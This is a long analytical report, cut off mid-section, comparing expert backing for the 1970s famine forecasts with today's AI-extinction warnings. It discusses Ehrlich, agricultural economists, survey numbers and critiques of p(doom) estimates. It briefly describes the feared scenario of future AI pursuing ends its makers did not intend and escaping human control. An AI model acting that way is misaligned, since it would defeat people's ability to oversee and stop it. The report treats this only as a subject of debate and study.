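# Expert Support for 1970s Famine Warnings and for AI Extinction Warnings Compared

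## The famine warnings, the AI warnings and the comparison between them

From about 1968 to 1980, some scientists and popular writers forecast that the growing human population would soon outrun its supply of food, or of oil and minerals, and that mass death would follow within a decade or two. The predicted mass death did not occur. In the 2020s, many AI researchers and heads of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and their critics often respond that scientists have wrongly predicted catastrophe before. One reply is that specialists in food supply and population rejected the famine forecasts, whereas a good share of the people who study and build AI take the extinction warning seriously.

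### What Ehrlich forecast

Paul Ehrlich made the best-known forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and it is the one critics of AI warnings usually cite. Others made similar forecasts, including William and Paul Paddock in *Famine 1975!* (1967) and, for resources in general, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Ehrlich's book opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programs anyone began, and that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He argued that more food would only buy time and that the remedy was population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

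The forecast depended on whether food production could keep up with population growth. The world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of most poor countries every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food supply in that time just to keep its people as badly fed as before, and it needs twice the roads, power, doctors and teachers too. Ehrlich thought food production in the poor countries had begun to fall behind population growth around 1958, and pointed to 1966, when food per person fell by 2 percent worldwide. His main example was India, whose government hoped the country would feed itself by 1971. Ehrlich called this a fantasy and said he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected it by then, "if ever".

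The dates vary a little from chapter to chapter. In one place Ehrlich expected large famines in the next decade or so, and in another possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's". The second passage is more guarded than the prologue because its dates depend on the pessimists being correct. Even if the optimists were correct, the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two more decades. Ehrlich judged that most of the evidence favored the pessimists.

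Ehrlich was an eminent scientist, though not in agriculture. According to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), he received a doctorate in entomology, the study of insects, from the University of Kansas in 1957, joined Stanford two years later, and worked mainly on butterfly populations, bird communities and the plants that insects eat. His 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and their host plants drive each other's evolution. His later honors included membership of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Crafoord Prize, which covers fields without a Nobel. The book made him famous outside science. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, it sold more than 2 million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, aged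 93, and his reputation is still disputed. In December, Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) attacked a eulogy in the Academy's own journal for calling him a visionary.

None of this made Ehrlich a specialist on famine, if a specialist is someone whose research field covers how the catastrophe would happen. Famine was predicted because harvests would fail to keep up with births, which is a subject for agricultural economists and demographers. Ehrlich's claim to expertise was not absurd, since population biologists study how animals outgrow their food. But he studied butterflies, and people, unlike butterflies, can increase their food supply by breeding new wheat or importing grain.

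### The record since 1968

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists famines since 1870 that killed 100,000 people or more. Its six entries for the 1970s add up to about 3.3 million deaths, most of them in Bangladesh in 1974 (1.5 million) and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge (1.2 million). Four more in the 1980s, in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Sudan, add about 1.6 million. These totals exclude the Biafran famine, which killed some 1.3 million people, because it ran from 1968 to 1970. Even if the forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths in the 1970s meant only 200 million, it was about sixty times too high.

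Most of these people also did not die in the way Ehrlich described. The table attributes the deaths in Cambodia to Khmer Rouge policy, including enforced starvation, and those in Bangladesh to floods, the aftermath of civil war and a cut in American food aid. Famine deaths fell over the longer run. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famine killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022.

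These numbers are rough. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes the methods used to estimate deaths in African famines of the 1970s to 1990s as often no better than those of a century earlier, and sometimes worse. Historians also disagree about particular famines. Cormac Ó Gráda's list, as Econlib reports it, has no famine after 1968 that clearly killed more than a million people, which contradicts the figures above for Bangladesh and Cambodia. But the estimates differ by a few million deaths, so a forecast of hundreds of millions is wrong under either set of figures.

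A better objection in Ehrlich's defense is that the Foundation's catalog may have missed many of the deaths he forecast. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) explains that the catalog covers distinct episodes and leaves out chronic hunger, and Ehrlich's own figure for 1968, at least 3.5 million deaths from starvation, was largely a figure for chronic hunger. The world death rate can test this objection because it includes deaths from every cause. Two hundred million extra deaths over ten years, in a population of roughly 4 billion, would have added about 5 deaths per 1,000 people each year. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* gives the rate as 12 per 1,000 in 1968 and 8 in 2023, a fall of 4.

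Food production has grown faster than population since the 1960s. World crop tonnage per person has risen by over 40 percent since 1961, according to Resilience's *Food and agriculture number crunching, part 1* (2022), though livestock eat part of that. Calories per person, a closer measure of what people eat, are up by more than a third since the 1960s, according to Reason. Most of the extra food came from land that was already farmed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Background Data on Food Security* (2020) shows that cereal and meat production grew significantly faster than either population or cropland between 1960 and 2010. Econlib notes that India became self-sufficient in grain by 1974, largely because of wheat bred by Norman Borlaug. In 1968 Ehrlich had listed the new wheat and rice varieties among the hopeful signs, but thought it too early to say what they could do.

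Ehrlich never gave up the underlying view. Forty years later, *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) suggested that the original book's basic message had become more important since it first appeared.

### The AI warning

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the most widely cited statement of the AI warning on May 30, 2023. The one-sentence statement, quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The fear is about future systems rather than present ones. The usual fear is that people will build AI more capable than themselves, that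 it will pursue ends its makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop it.

The sentence is much less specific than Ehrlich's prologue. It gives no date, no probability, and no estimate of deaths short of extinction. A signer might think extinction is nearly certain, or might put the chance at 2 percent and consider that intolerable.

### Three strengths of claim

The comparison depends heavily on the difference between three kinds of claim. A problem claim is that something is a serious problem deserving action, with no forecast of catastrophe. A risk claim is that a catastrophe has a probability too large to ignore, such as 5 percent. A doom forecast is a prediction that a catastrophe will happen, or almost certainly will, usually within a stated time.

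Each era produced all three kinds of claim, sometimes from the same author. Ehrlich ended the main text with a problem claim, that more than half the world was already living in misery and that this alone should move people to act, "regardless of the exact dimensions of the future disaster". Similarly, the Center for AI Safety called, in the same press release, for addressing the harms from AI that people already feel. Ehrlich also made a risk claim in 1968, in a passage on epidemics that describes a lethal new strain of influenza spreading through a crowded and hungry population. He called 500 million deaths from it "not inconceivable", which is much weaker than a prediction. The 2023 statement is also a risk claim. It gives no number, but ranking extinction with nuclear war would make little sense for anyone who thought the chance negligible.

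The prologue of *The Population Bomb* forecasts doom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, comes close to doing the same. He argued in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds an AI smarter than humans, the expected outcome is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes this, along with his remark about seeing basically no hopeful outcomes. His forecast depends on somebody building such an AI, whereas Ehrlich predicted that famines would come regardless.

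If a forecaster is 95 percent sure of a famine and no famine comes, the forecaster's reasoning was probably flawed. If the forecaster put the chance at 5 percent, they also expected no famine, and an uneventful decade is almost no evidence about whether 5 percent was a sensible figure. The failure of the forecast in Ehrlich's prologue is therefore good evidence against the prologue, but much weaker evidence against people who said in 1968 that mass famine was a danger worth guarding against.

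Anyone who counts experts can make the same mistake. An agronomist in 1968 who put the chance of Ehrlich's famines at 10 percent would have said no if asked whether hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and would be counted among the specialists who rejected the warning. An AI researcher who is asked today for the probability of extinction and answers 10 percent is counted among those who take the warning seriously, even though both experts consider their catastrophe equally likely. A defender of the AI warnings who compares experts this way will find a large difference in support that comes from the wording of the questions.

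Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing a claim that a problem is grave with a forecast of near-certain disaster. They might collect statements from around 1970 that population growth was a grave problem, note that few AI researchers consider extinction almost certain, and conclude that experts backed the famine warning more strongly than they back the AI one. Endorsement here means recorded agreement with a stated claim through a survey answer, a signature, a report or a publication. It can be compared across the two eras only when the stated claims are equally strong.

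### The comparison as an argument

Critics who compare the famine and AI warnings rarely choose claims of equal strength. Pessimists Archive comes closer by comparing two doom forecasters, Ehrlich and Yudkowsky, and predicts that history will treat them alike. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, a September 2026 editorial in Issues & Insights, makes a looser comparison. It places Ehrlich's 1970 statement that 100 to 200 million people a year "will be starving to death" next to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, and calls Coxon's warning a grim prediction. But Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, which is both a claim about risk and a report of what a group of experts thinks.

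With the rhetoric removed, the argument runs like this:

1. Around 1970, scientists warned that a catastrophe was coming.
2. They were wrong.
3. Scientists now warn of a catastrophe from AI.
4. Therefore they are probably wrong again.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps only if the two warnings belong to the same reference class, meaning the group of past cases used to judge how a new case is likely to turn out.

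The reply about expert support is an objection to step 1, not step 2, and it depends on what "scientists" means. If it means specialists, the reply is that step 1 is false, because a butterfly expert, not the specialists, warned of Ehrlich's famines. If it means anyone with a scientific career, step 1 is true but describes a different sort of warning from the one in step 3, whose supporters include many people who work on the technology itself. Either way, the difference between the cases weakens the inference from one to the other. The reply does not address the critics' other arguments. Pessimists Archive also argues that evolution inclines people to see doom where there is none, and that chess computers are a poor model for what AI could do in the real world, and a survey of experts does not settle either point.

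*The Population Bomb* contains mixed evidence on whether step 1 is false in the way the reply requires. Ehrlich acknowledged that after the good harvests of 1967 some agriculturists, especially at the US Department of Agriculture, had moved from pessimism to "limited optimism". That fits the reply, although it also means they had been pessimists shortly before. Ehrlich could also quote experts in support of his warning, such as Louis Bean, who gave two-to-one odds that India's grain output over the next two or three years would stay between 88 and 96 million tons, too little for its rising population. Ehrlich used this forecast of a shortfall in one country, which had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, to support a forecast of famine across the world.

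## Three views of what expert support shows

People on both sides generally accept that eminent scientists have warned about AI, but they disagree about how much weight the warnings deserve. Some argue that eminent people also backed the 1970s famine warnings, so support of this kind does not protect against error. Others reply that the people warning about AI have the relevant expertise, which Ehrlich's admirers lacked. A third group thinks that even experts in the field have no tested method for estimating the chance of extinction, so their agreement does not settle whether the warnings are right.

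### Eminent people have backed false alarms

Archie McKenzie, who wrote the Pessimists Archive essay in March 2023, grants that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky both look credible. He writes that they are people "you want to take seriously" and that they "associate with academics, philosophers, and research scientists". McKenzie thinks such respectability has misled the world before. By his account, the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, which led to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China.

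McKenzie names no agricultural economist or demographer who expected Ehrlich's famines. The people he names as taking AI risk seriously are Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Andrew Yang, none of whom is an AI researcher. All three signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His essay is good evidence that clever and powerful people can fall for a bad forecast, but it doesn't show whether the specialists fell for this one.

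In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that when India asked the World Bank for help in 1975, the bank made its support conditional on more sterilizations. He adds that the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations provided much of the money for the campaign that followed, which sterilized about eight million people in two years, many of them by force. Ehrlich won a MacArthur "genius" prize in 1990 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2012.

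This record is damning, but it mostly concerns support for population control. A foundation could pay for sterilizations because it thought a growing population would keep India poor, without expecting hundreds of millions of people to starve. The prizes are even weaker evidence of support for the forecast. They came after the 1970s had passed without the famines Ehrlich predicted, so the prize committees can hardly have been endorsing his dates.

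The economics writer Noah Smith makes the argument about experts more directly in Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*. When viewers mocked the television program *60 Minutes* for interviewing the 90-year-old Ehrlich, he responded on Twitter by citing his academic credentials and the peer review of *The Population Bomb*. Smith thinks this expert support makes matters worse. He argues that someone who is spectacularly wrong "with the approval of a community of experts" does more damage than a lone crank, because a whole field that the public relies on has also failed. If Smith is right that experts approved, expert signatures give little assurance that the AI warnings are correct. But he relies on Ehrlich's own account of who approved. Even if other biologists did review the book, their approval would be weak evidence about wheat yields.

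Ehrlich and Ehrlich made a more modest claim in the abstract of their 2009 article, writing that people had both praised and vilified the book but that there had been "no controversy over its significance" in drawing attention to population. Even if that is true, it shows at most agreement that population growth was a problem. A scientist could accept that the book made people think about population growth and still consider the famine forecast absurd.

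A year earlier, Ehrlich (2008), in *Demography and Policy*, complained that on the biggest environmental issue most demographers "either are not asked or don't speak out". He cited a 2006 news article in *Science* as showing that demographers had almost no appreciation of how population and consumption were ruining the Earth's life-support systems. His complaint is about demographers in the 2000s, so it doesn't establish what they thought in 1968. But by his own account he lacked the vocal support of most demographers, one of the two professions whose opinion matters most here.

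Critics of the AI warnings have better examples than Ehrlich. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives some in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which doesn't mention Ehrlich. His best is Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that "the world is moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Morgenthau was forecasting doom within his own specialty, the causes of war between great powers. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, lists the warnings of Hinton, Bengio and other AI researchers, then recalls Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which said in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". The physicists knew how the bombs worked but had no special knowledge of whether governments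 would use them.

These cases show that specialists can issue confident but mistaken forecasts of doom, but they don't show how often this happens, because Mueller and Miron chose forecasts that had failed. Mueller calls Morgenthau "far from unusual" but gives no count of what other scholars of international relations expected. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* has the same weakness. It lists AI after many predicted catastrophes that never came, including the population bomb and peak oil, and laments that "people who should know better" are now talking about extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) tells a similar history from the First World War onward, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

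Alexander objected to this way of arguing in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, and that a list of false alarms is useful only to someone who has shown that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. He doubted that anyone had. His objection doesn't depend on expert support, so it would apply even if all agronomists had agreed with Ehrlich.

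Mueller also complains that today's alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau, because if they give extinction a 10 percent chance over the next decade and it doesn't happen, they can say they were 90 percent right. He is correct that a safe decade would barely count against their forecast. Someone who starts out evenly split between a 10 percent risk and no risk should still, after ten safe years, give the 10 percent figure about a 47 percent chance of being right. But a dry day also barely counts against a weather forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance of rain. We trust weather forecasters because we can check thousands of their forecasts, and nobody can do that for extinction.

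### Ehrlich's supporters were the wrong experts

The reply about specialists holds only if the specialists of 1968 to 1980 declined to endorse the famine forecast and today's AI specialists endorse a claim of comparable strength. The writers who come closest to making this reply tend to argue for only one of these conditions.

The Washington Free Beacon's obituary essay *Insect-ifying Humanity* (2026) supports the historical half of this view, arguing that Ehrlich's knowledge was of butterfly populations. The half about AI is common in political debate. Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give this warning.

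Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more careful version on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *But experts don't all agree about the risks* notes that three scientists received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, speak out about the dangers of superintelligence, and the third, Yann LeCun, is dismissive. A companion page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes scientists' warnings. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people for arguments that would let him stop worrying and had not yet heard one. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence "could" lead to human extinction.

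These are claims about risk, whereas the book's title is a conditional forecast of doom. Bengio's 20 percent implies that he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so his support counts in favor of taking the danger seriously and somewhat against the claim that everyone dies. Ehrlich used Louis Bean's forecast for India in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that LeCun's dissent is a sign that AI is an immature field, because experts in a mature technical field don't usually disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They don't find this immaturity reassuring, though in most fields it would be. Physicists, for example, were nowhere near building a bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter. But their explanation also weakens the case for relying on expert support. If the field is too immature for LeCun's reassurance to be strong evidence, Bengio's 20 percent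 isn't strong evidence either.

A forum post called *Memetic Judo #1* comes closest to the whole reply. It answers people who dismiss AI warnings because doomsday prophets have always been wrong. One of its points is that Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, are all worried. Another, which Will Petillo contributed, is that most doomsday claims in history were religious and that only a small minority had the support of a large share of the relevant experts. Petillo thinks that minority has a respectable record, and he lists four members:

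- a Malthusian crisis, in which population outgrows food: false, though "not really a doomsday prediction per se";
- the hole in the ozone layer: true, but countries cooperated to stop it;
- climate change: probably true if nobody had acted, and probably mostly averted;
- nuclear war: true, but averted so far, with several near-misses.

The reply depends on Petillo's general argument, but his list contradicts the reply's account of the history. He counts the Malthusian warning among those that a large share of experts supported, even though he defends the AI warnings. If he is right, experts supported a warning of doom that proved wrong, as Smith says. But Petillo says that he wrote the list from memory and included the Malthusian case partly to avoid cherry-picking, so the list is weak evidence of what agronomists believed.

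Removing the Malthusian case would leave Petillo with three cases and no failures. But he classes all three as threats that people wholly or partly averted, and it is hard to check what would have happened otherwise. The record of expert-backed warnings therefore looks good or bad depending largely on who classifies the disasters that didn't happen. Chemists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and trace it to particular gases, but there is no comparable measure of how close the world came to nuclear war, and Mueller would count that case as one of his false alarms.

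### Nobody has a tested method

In September 2026, Coxon's resignation post started what *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes as an online panic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Several critics asked where such a number could come from.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air" and that no one seemed curious about how he had reached it. Ball accepts that Hubinger and Coxon are sincere, but he objects to treating people who build AI as authorities on whatever AI might do. He says that Hinton's claims about machine consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists, and that drug developers are equally unimpressed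 when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts that AI could end all disease in about a decade. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball criticized the assumption that since these people make the technology, "surely they know best". He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate and come to believe its own myth of genius.

Ball's examples show AI researchers commenting on subjects outside their field. Extinction is harder to classify because it doesn't clearly belong to another field. Whether it could happen depends partly on what future AI systems will be able to do and whether their makers can control them, and AI researchers know more about that than cognitive scientists or drug developers do. It also depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

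The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a probability of extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". The published figures she lists include Sam Altman's "more than zero", Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent and Yudkowsky's "more than 95" percent. She argues that a person who hears one of these numbers is trusting the speaker's reputation, because there is no method to trust. She doesn't think averaging helps, since it turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. She also quotes an admission, in a paper on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly. ESPAI polls authors at leading AI venues.

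Hinton agrees with much of this. He has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". He still warns people, so he evidently thinks one can have good reasons to fear something without being able to put a number on it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worked out the case against the numbers most fully in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways:

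1. By induction from similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
2. By deduction from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size rises. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
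3. By judgment, backed by a record of good forecasts on other questions. They think a good record on elections or wars doesn't carry over to an event so unlike them.

To show that only judgment is left, they cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Most participants explained their reasoning with the kind of stories about superintelligent AI that anybody might tell.

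Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can exaggerate small risks and still have a good record. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better.

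That number comes from an unusual setup in which the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell the forecasters apart. So a test could in principle detect exaggeration of small risks. But about five of the thousand events would have to happen, and the questions would have to resemble extinction by AI closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over. Nobody has such a set of questions, so the practical conclusion still holds.

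Other writers on forecasting have objected to the essay. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends giving probabilities for rare and unprecedented events and thinks they can help with policy. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a long record of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, since they say they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments using these particular probabilities to restrict people's freedom.

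A reader commenting under the essay raised an objection that is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk? They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions. That may be a sound principle for a government, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and without a tested method for estimating that risk, 0.01 percent is as much a guess as 10 percent.

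None of these critics of the numbers discusses Ehrlich, and their argument applies much less well to famine. In 1968 agricultural economists had decades of figures for harvests, births and grain trade, and they could check a forecast against the next year's crop. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, they had both a reference class and something like a theory. Their judgment on the famine forecast, whether for or against, therefore deserved considerable weight, and more than an AI researcher's judgment on extinction. This is another difference between the two cases, and it weakens the defense of the AI warnings, because if the specialists of 1968 did reject Ehrlich, they had better tools for judging his forecast than AI researchers have now for judging extinction.

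### The questions that divide the views

These disagreements depend on four questions, the simplest of which is what specialists said at the time. If agricultural economists and demographers expected mass famine in the 1970s, the reply about specialists fails and Smith is right about the community of experts. If they only called population growth a grave problem, Ehrlich is a poor example of expert error, although Morgenthau remains a good one.

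What AI researchers say now matters just as much. The published warnings come from a small number of famous people and laboratory employees, who may not be typical. LeCun, who disagrees with the warnings, also has a Turing Award. A few names on each side can't show what the rest of the field thinks, or whether other researchers accept a risk claim or only a problem claim.

Both answers depend on who counts as a specialist. Ehrlich counts under a loose standard that admits scientists from neighboring subjects. A strict standard excludes him, but it might also exclude someone who makes image classifiers more accurate and has never studied whether people could lose control of an AI system. Defenders of the AI warnings will be tempted to apply the strict standard to 1968 and the loose one to today, and critics will be tempted to do the opposite.

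The forum essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a number of experts who share the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence. How much expert agreement counts as evidence depends on how the experts reached it. If a thousand researchers each came to worry about extinction from AI through their own work, their concern would be hard to dismiss, even if none of them could defend a specific probability. But a survey of all thousand would add little to reading a few writers if most of the researchers had taken the worry from them.

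## What agricultural economists said about famine

Agricultural economists study harvests, the grain trade and what people can afford to eat, so they are the closest to specialists on Ehrlich's forecast. Most of those who published on it between 1967 and 1975 thought the world could grow enough food for its rising population. They expected much hunger to continue, and some feared shortages in particular countries, but they did not expect hundreds of millions of people to starve. Most of the writers who forecast famine on that scale had trained in other fields.

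### The surplus forecast of 1967

Famine was a reasonable fear in the mid-1960s, when India had two droughts in a row and the Soviet Union had two failed harvests. The Economic Research Service, the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, reported in *Current World Food Situation* (1967) that India was still short of food in 1966 and that output per person in the poorer countries of Africa had fallen for the third year running. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that the world was losing the race between food supply and population.

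That August the Department published a forecast of surplus, *World Food Situation, Prospects for World Grain Production, Consumption, and Trade*, by Martin Abel and Anthony Rojko (1967). They projected grain output to 1980, using grain as a stand-in for food because most food comes from it directly or through livestock. If harvests in poor countries kept growing at their past rate, those countries would have to import 54 to 58 million tons of grain a year by 1980, about twice as much as in 1964/65. Rich countries could supply all of it and still have the capacity to grow some 30 million tons more than anyone would buy. Any shortages would come from how food, or the capacity to grow it, was distributed among countries.

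A few months later, Abel (1967), in *A New Look at the World Food Situation*, told a farm conference that "the vast majority of informed people" thought the food problem could be solved without mass famine, though at great cost and with periodic shortages in some countries. He said a few people thought there was no problem, and some others saw the world "doomed to eventual and widespread famine". His account is useful because he knew the field, but he was a government official defending his own forecast, he gave no count, and "informed people" could include anyone he agreed with.

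The forecast itself was also open to a serious objection. Earlier studies had estimated how much grain the poor countries would need for an adequate diet, while Abel and Rojko estimated how much they would be able to buy. Resources' *Fighting Hunger* pointed out that this change accounted for much of the difference in the results. A family too poor to buy grain adds nothing to demand, so the world can have a surplus while people starve. The president's science advisers had remarked that, measured this way, a food gap can never exist. Abel and Rojko acknowledged that using their data to make the old comparison, between needs in the poor countries and production in the United States alone, would give the old gloomy answer. They also expected the poor countries to reach minimum calorie standards by 1980 only if growth in their grain output rose to 4 percent a year, which they thought most unlikely.

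Resources also suggested a political motive. American farmers harvested nearly 250 million bushels more wheat in 1967 than in 1966, prices fell, and the government now wanted farmers to plant less. A forecast of surplus suited that policy, as alarm had suited the previous one. This gives Ehrlich little support, because the objection was that the Department's definition left out hunger that already existed, whereas he had predicted a large rise in deaths. The objection does narrow the economists' claim, however. They thought that the world's farmers would not cause a famine, which left open the possibility that governments might.

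Willard Cochrane, an agricultural economist and former senior official at the Department, took a similar view in *The World Food Problem: A Guardedly Optimistic View* (1969). According to Kirkus Reviews, he thought demand for food was outrunning supply and causing political unrest, but rejected the "Cassandras" and saw no immediate threat of world starvation. He wanted a combination of remedies, including family planning. In this report's terms, Cochrane made a problem claim and denied the doom forecast.

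Colin Clark, who directed Oxford's institute for agricultural economics, was far less guarded. In *Population Growth and Land Use* (1967), he calculated that the earth could feed 47 billion people on an American diet. He was estimating what the land could yield if people farmed it all well, which is not evidence about what would happen in India in 1975. Clark had studied chemistry at Oxford before he turned to economics, so there were people without formal training in economics on both sides of the debate.

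Walter Schmitt, who worked on the physical limits of food production and disclaimed any expertise in economics, noticed the same division. He contrasted the alarm of Ehrlich and the Paddock brothers with "the optimism of many food specialists". But Schmitt (1970), in *World Food*, also said the Department of Agriculture had projected worldwide famine for the 1980s, the opposite of what it had published in 1967. He may have been thinking of one of the older studies. If so, part of the specialists' reputation for alarm came from forecasts that the department had since replaced.

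### The people who forecast famine

William Paddock was an agronomist (a crop and soil scientist), and his brother Paul was a retired diplomat. Their 1967 book *Famine 1975!* forecast famine for the year in its title. *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review, summarizes their argument that farming in the poor countries was almost static while death rates fell and birth rates stayed high, so that nearly half the people there were under fifteen. The Paddocks agreed that food output could rise a great deal and that birth rates could fall, but they thought neither could happen in time.

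The Paddocks chose 1975 because they calculated that from then on the United States would be unable to feed the hungry countries as well as its own people and its paying customers. They also assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would contribute nothing significant. Abel and Rojko counted every country's harvests, including those three, which is one of the main reasons they projected a surplus instead of a famine.

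The Paddocks expected that there would not be enough food for everyone, so they proposed triage, the sorting of the wounded by army doctors who cannot treat them all. America would send food only to countries that could not survive without help but were not past saving. They judged India past saving. Within three years India was harvesting far more wheat than ever before, so a government that had followed their advice would have abandoned hundreds of millions of people because of a mistaken forecast.

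The reply about specialists needs qualifying, because William Paddock, unlike Ehrlich, was a specialist on part of the question. He was an agronomist rather than an economist, but agronomists study whether harvests can grow, which is half of the mechanism behind the predicted famine.

Raymond Ewell, a chemist who had become an authority on fertilizer, warned in the mid-1960s that if trends continued, serious famine would reach India, Pakistan and China in the early 1970s and most of the poor world by 1980. The trend in his own field did not continue. India's farmers used 538,000 tons of nitrogen fertilizer in 1964–65 and 1.2 million tons five years later.

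Those figures come from Borlaug (1970), in *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, his Nobel Peace Prize lecture. Norman Borlaug was a plant pathologist who had bred the short-stemmed wheat that raised harvests in India and Pakistan. India's wheat crop rose from a record 12.3 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and Pakistan's rose from 4.6 to 8.4 million tons over the same years. The new plants could use heavy doses of fertilizer without falling over, and gave at least twice as much extra grain for each kilogram of nitrogen as the old ones.

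Both sides can quote Borlaug's lecture. He called population growth a "monster" and an impending doom, and he said that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago". He described the success of the new wheat as temporary. But he also thought countries could feed their people for the next three decades if they used the new methods fully, which contradicts Ehrlich's forecast of famines in the 1970s. He warned about the years after 2000 only if people kept having children at the same rate. He expected that they would not, and said he was optimistic. It makes little sense to count him as a supporter of Ehrlich's forecast, though he plainly thought population growth was a grave problem.

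But his remark about 1965 counts somewhat against the reply, because it confirms Ehrlich's observation that some specialists had only recently become hopeful, and their hope depended on seeds that few farmers had yet planted.

### The crisis of 1972 to 1974

The optimists' forecasts soon looked wrong. Abel and Rojko had expected the main problem of the 1970s to be grain that was too cheap, and the exporting countries acted on the same belief. Johnson (1975) recounts in *World Food Problems* that Australia, Canada and the United States cut their wheat area from 45 million hectares to 29 million between 1968 and 1970. The cut was largely deliberate, because their governments no longer wanted to pay to store the surplus.

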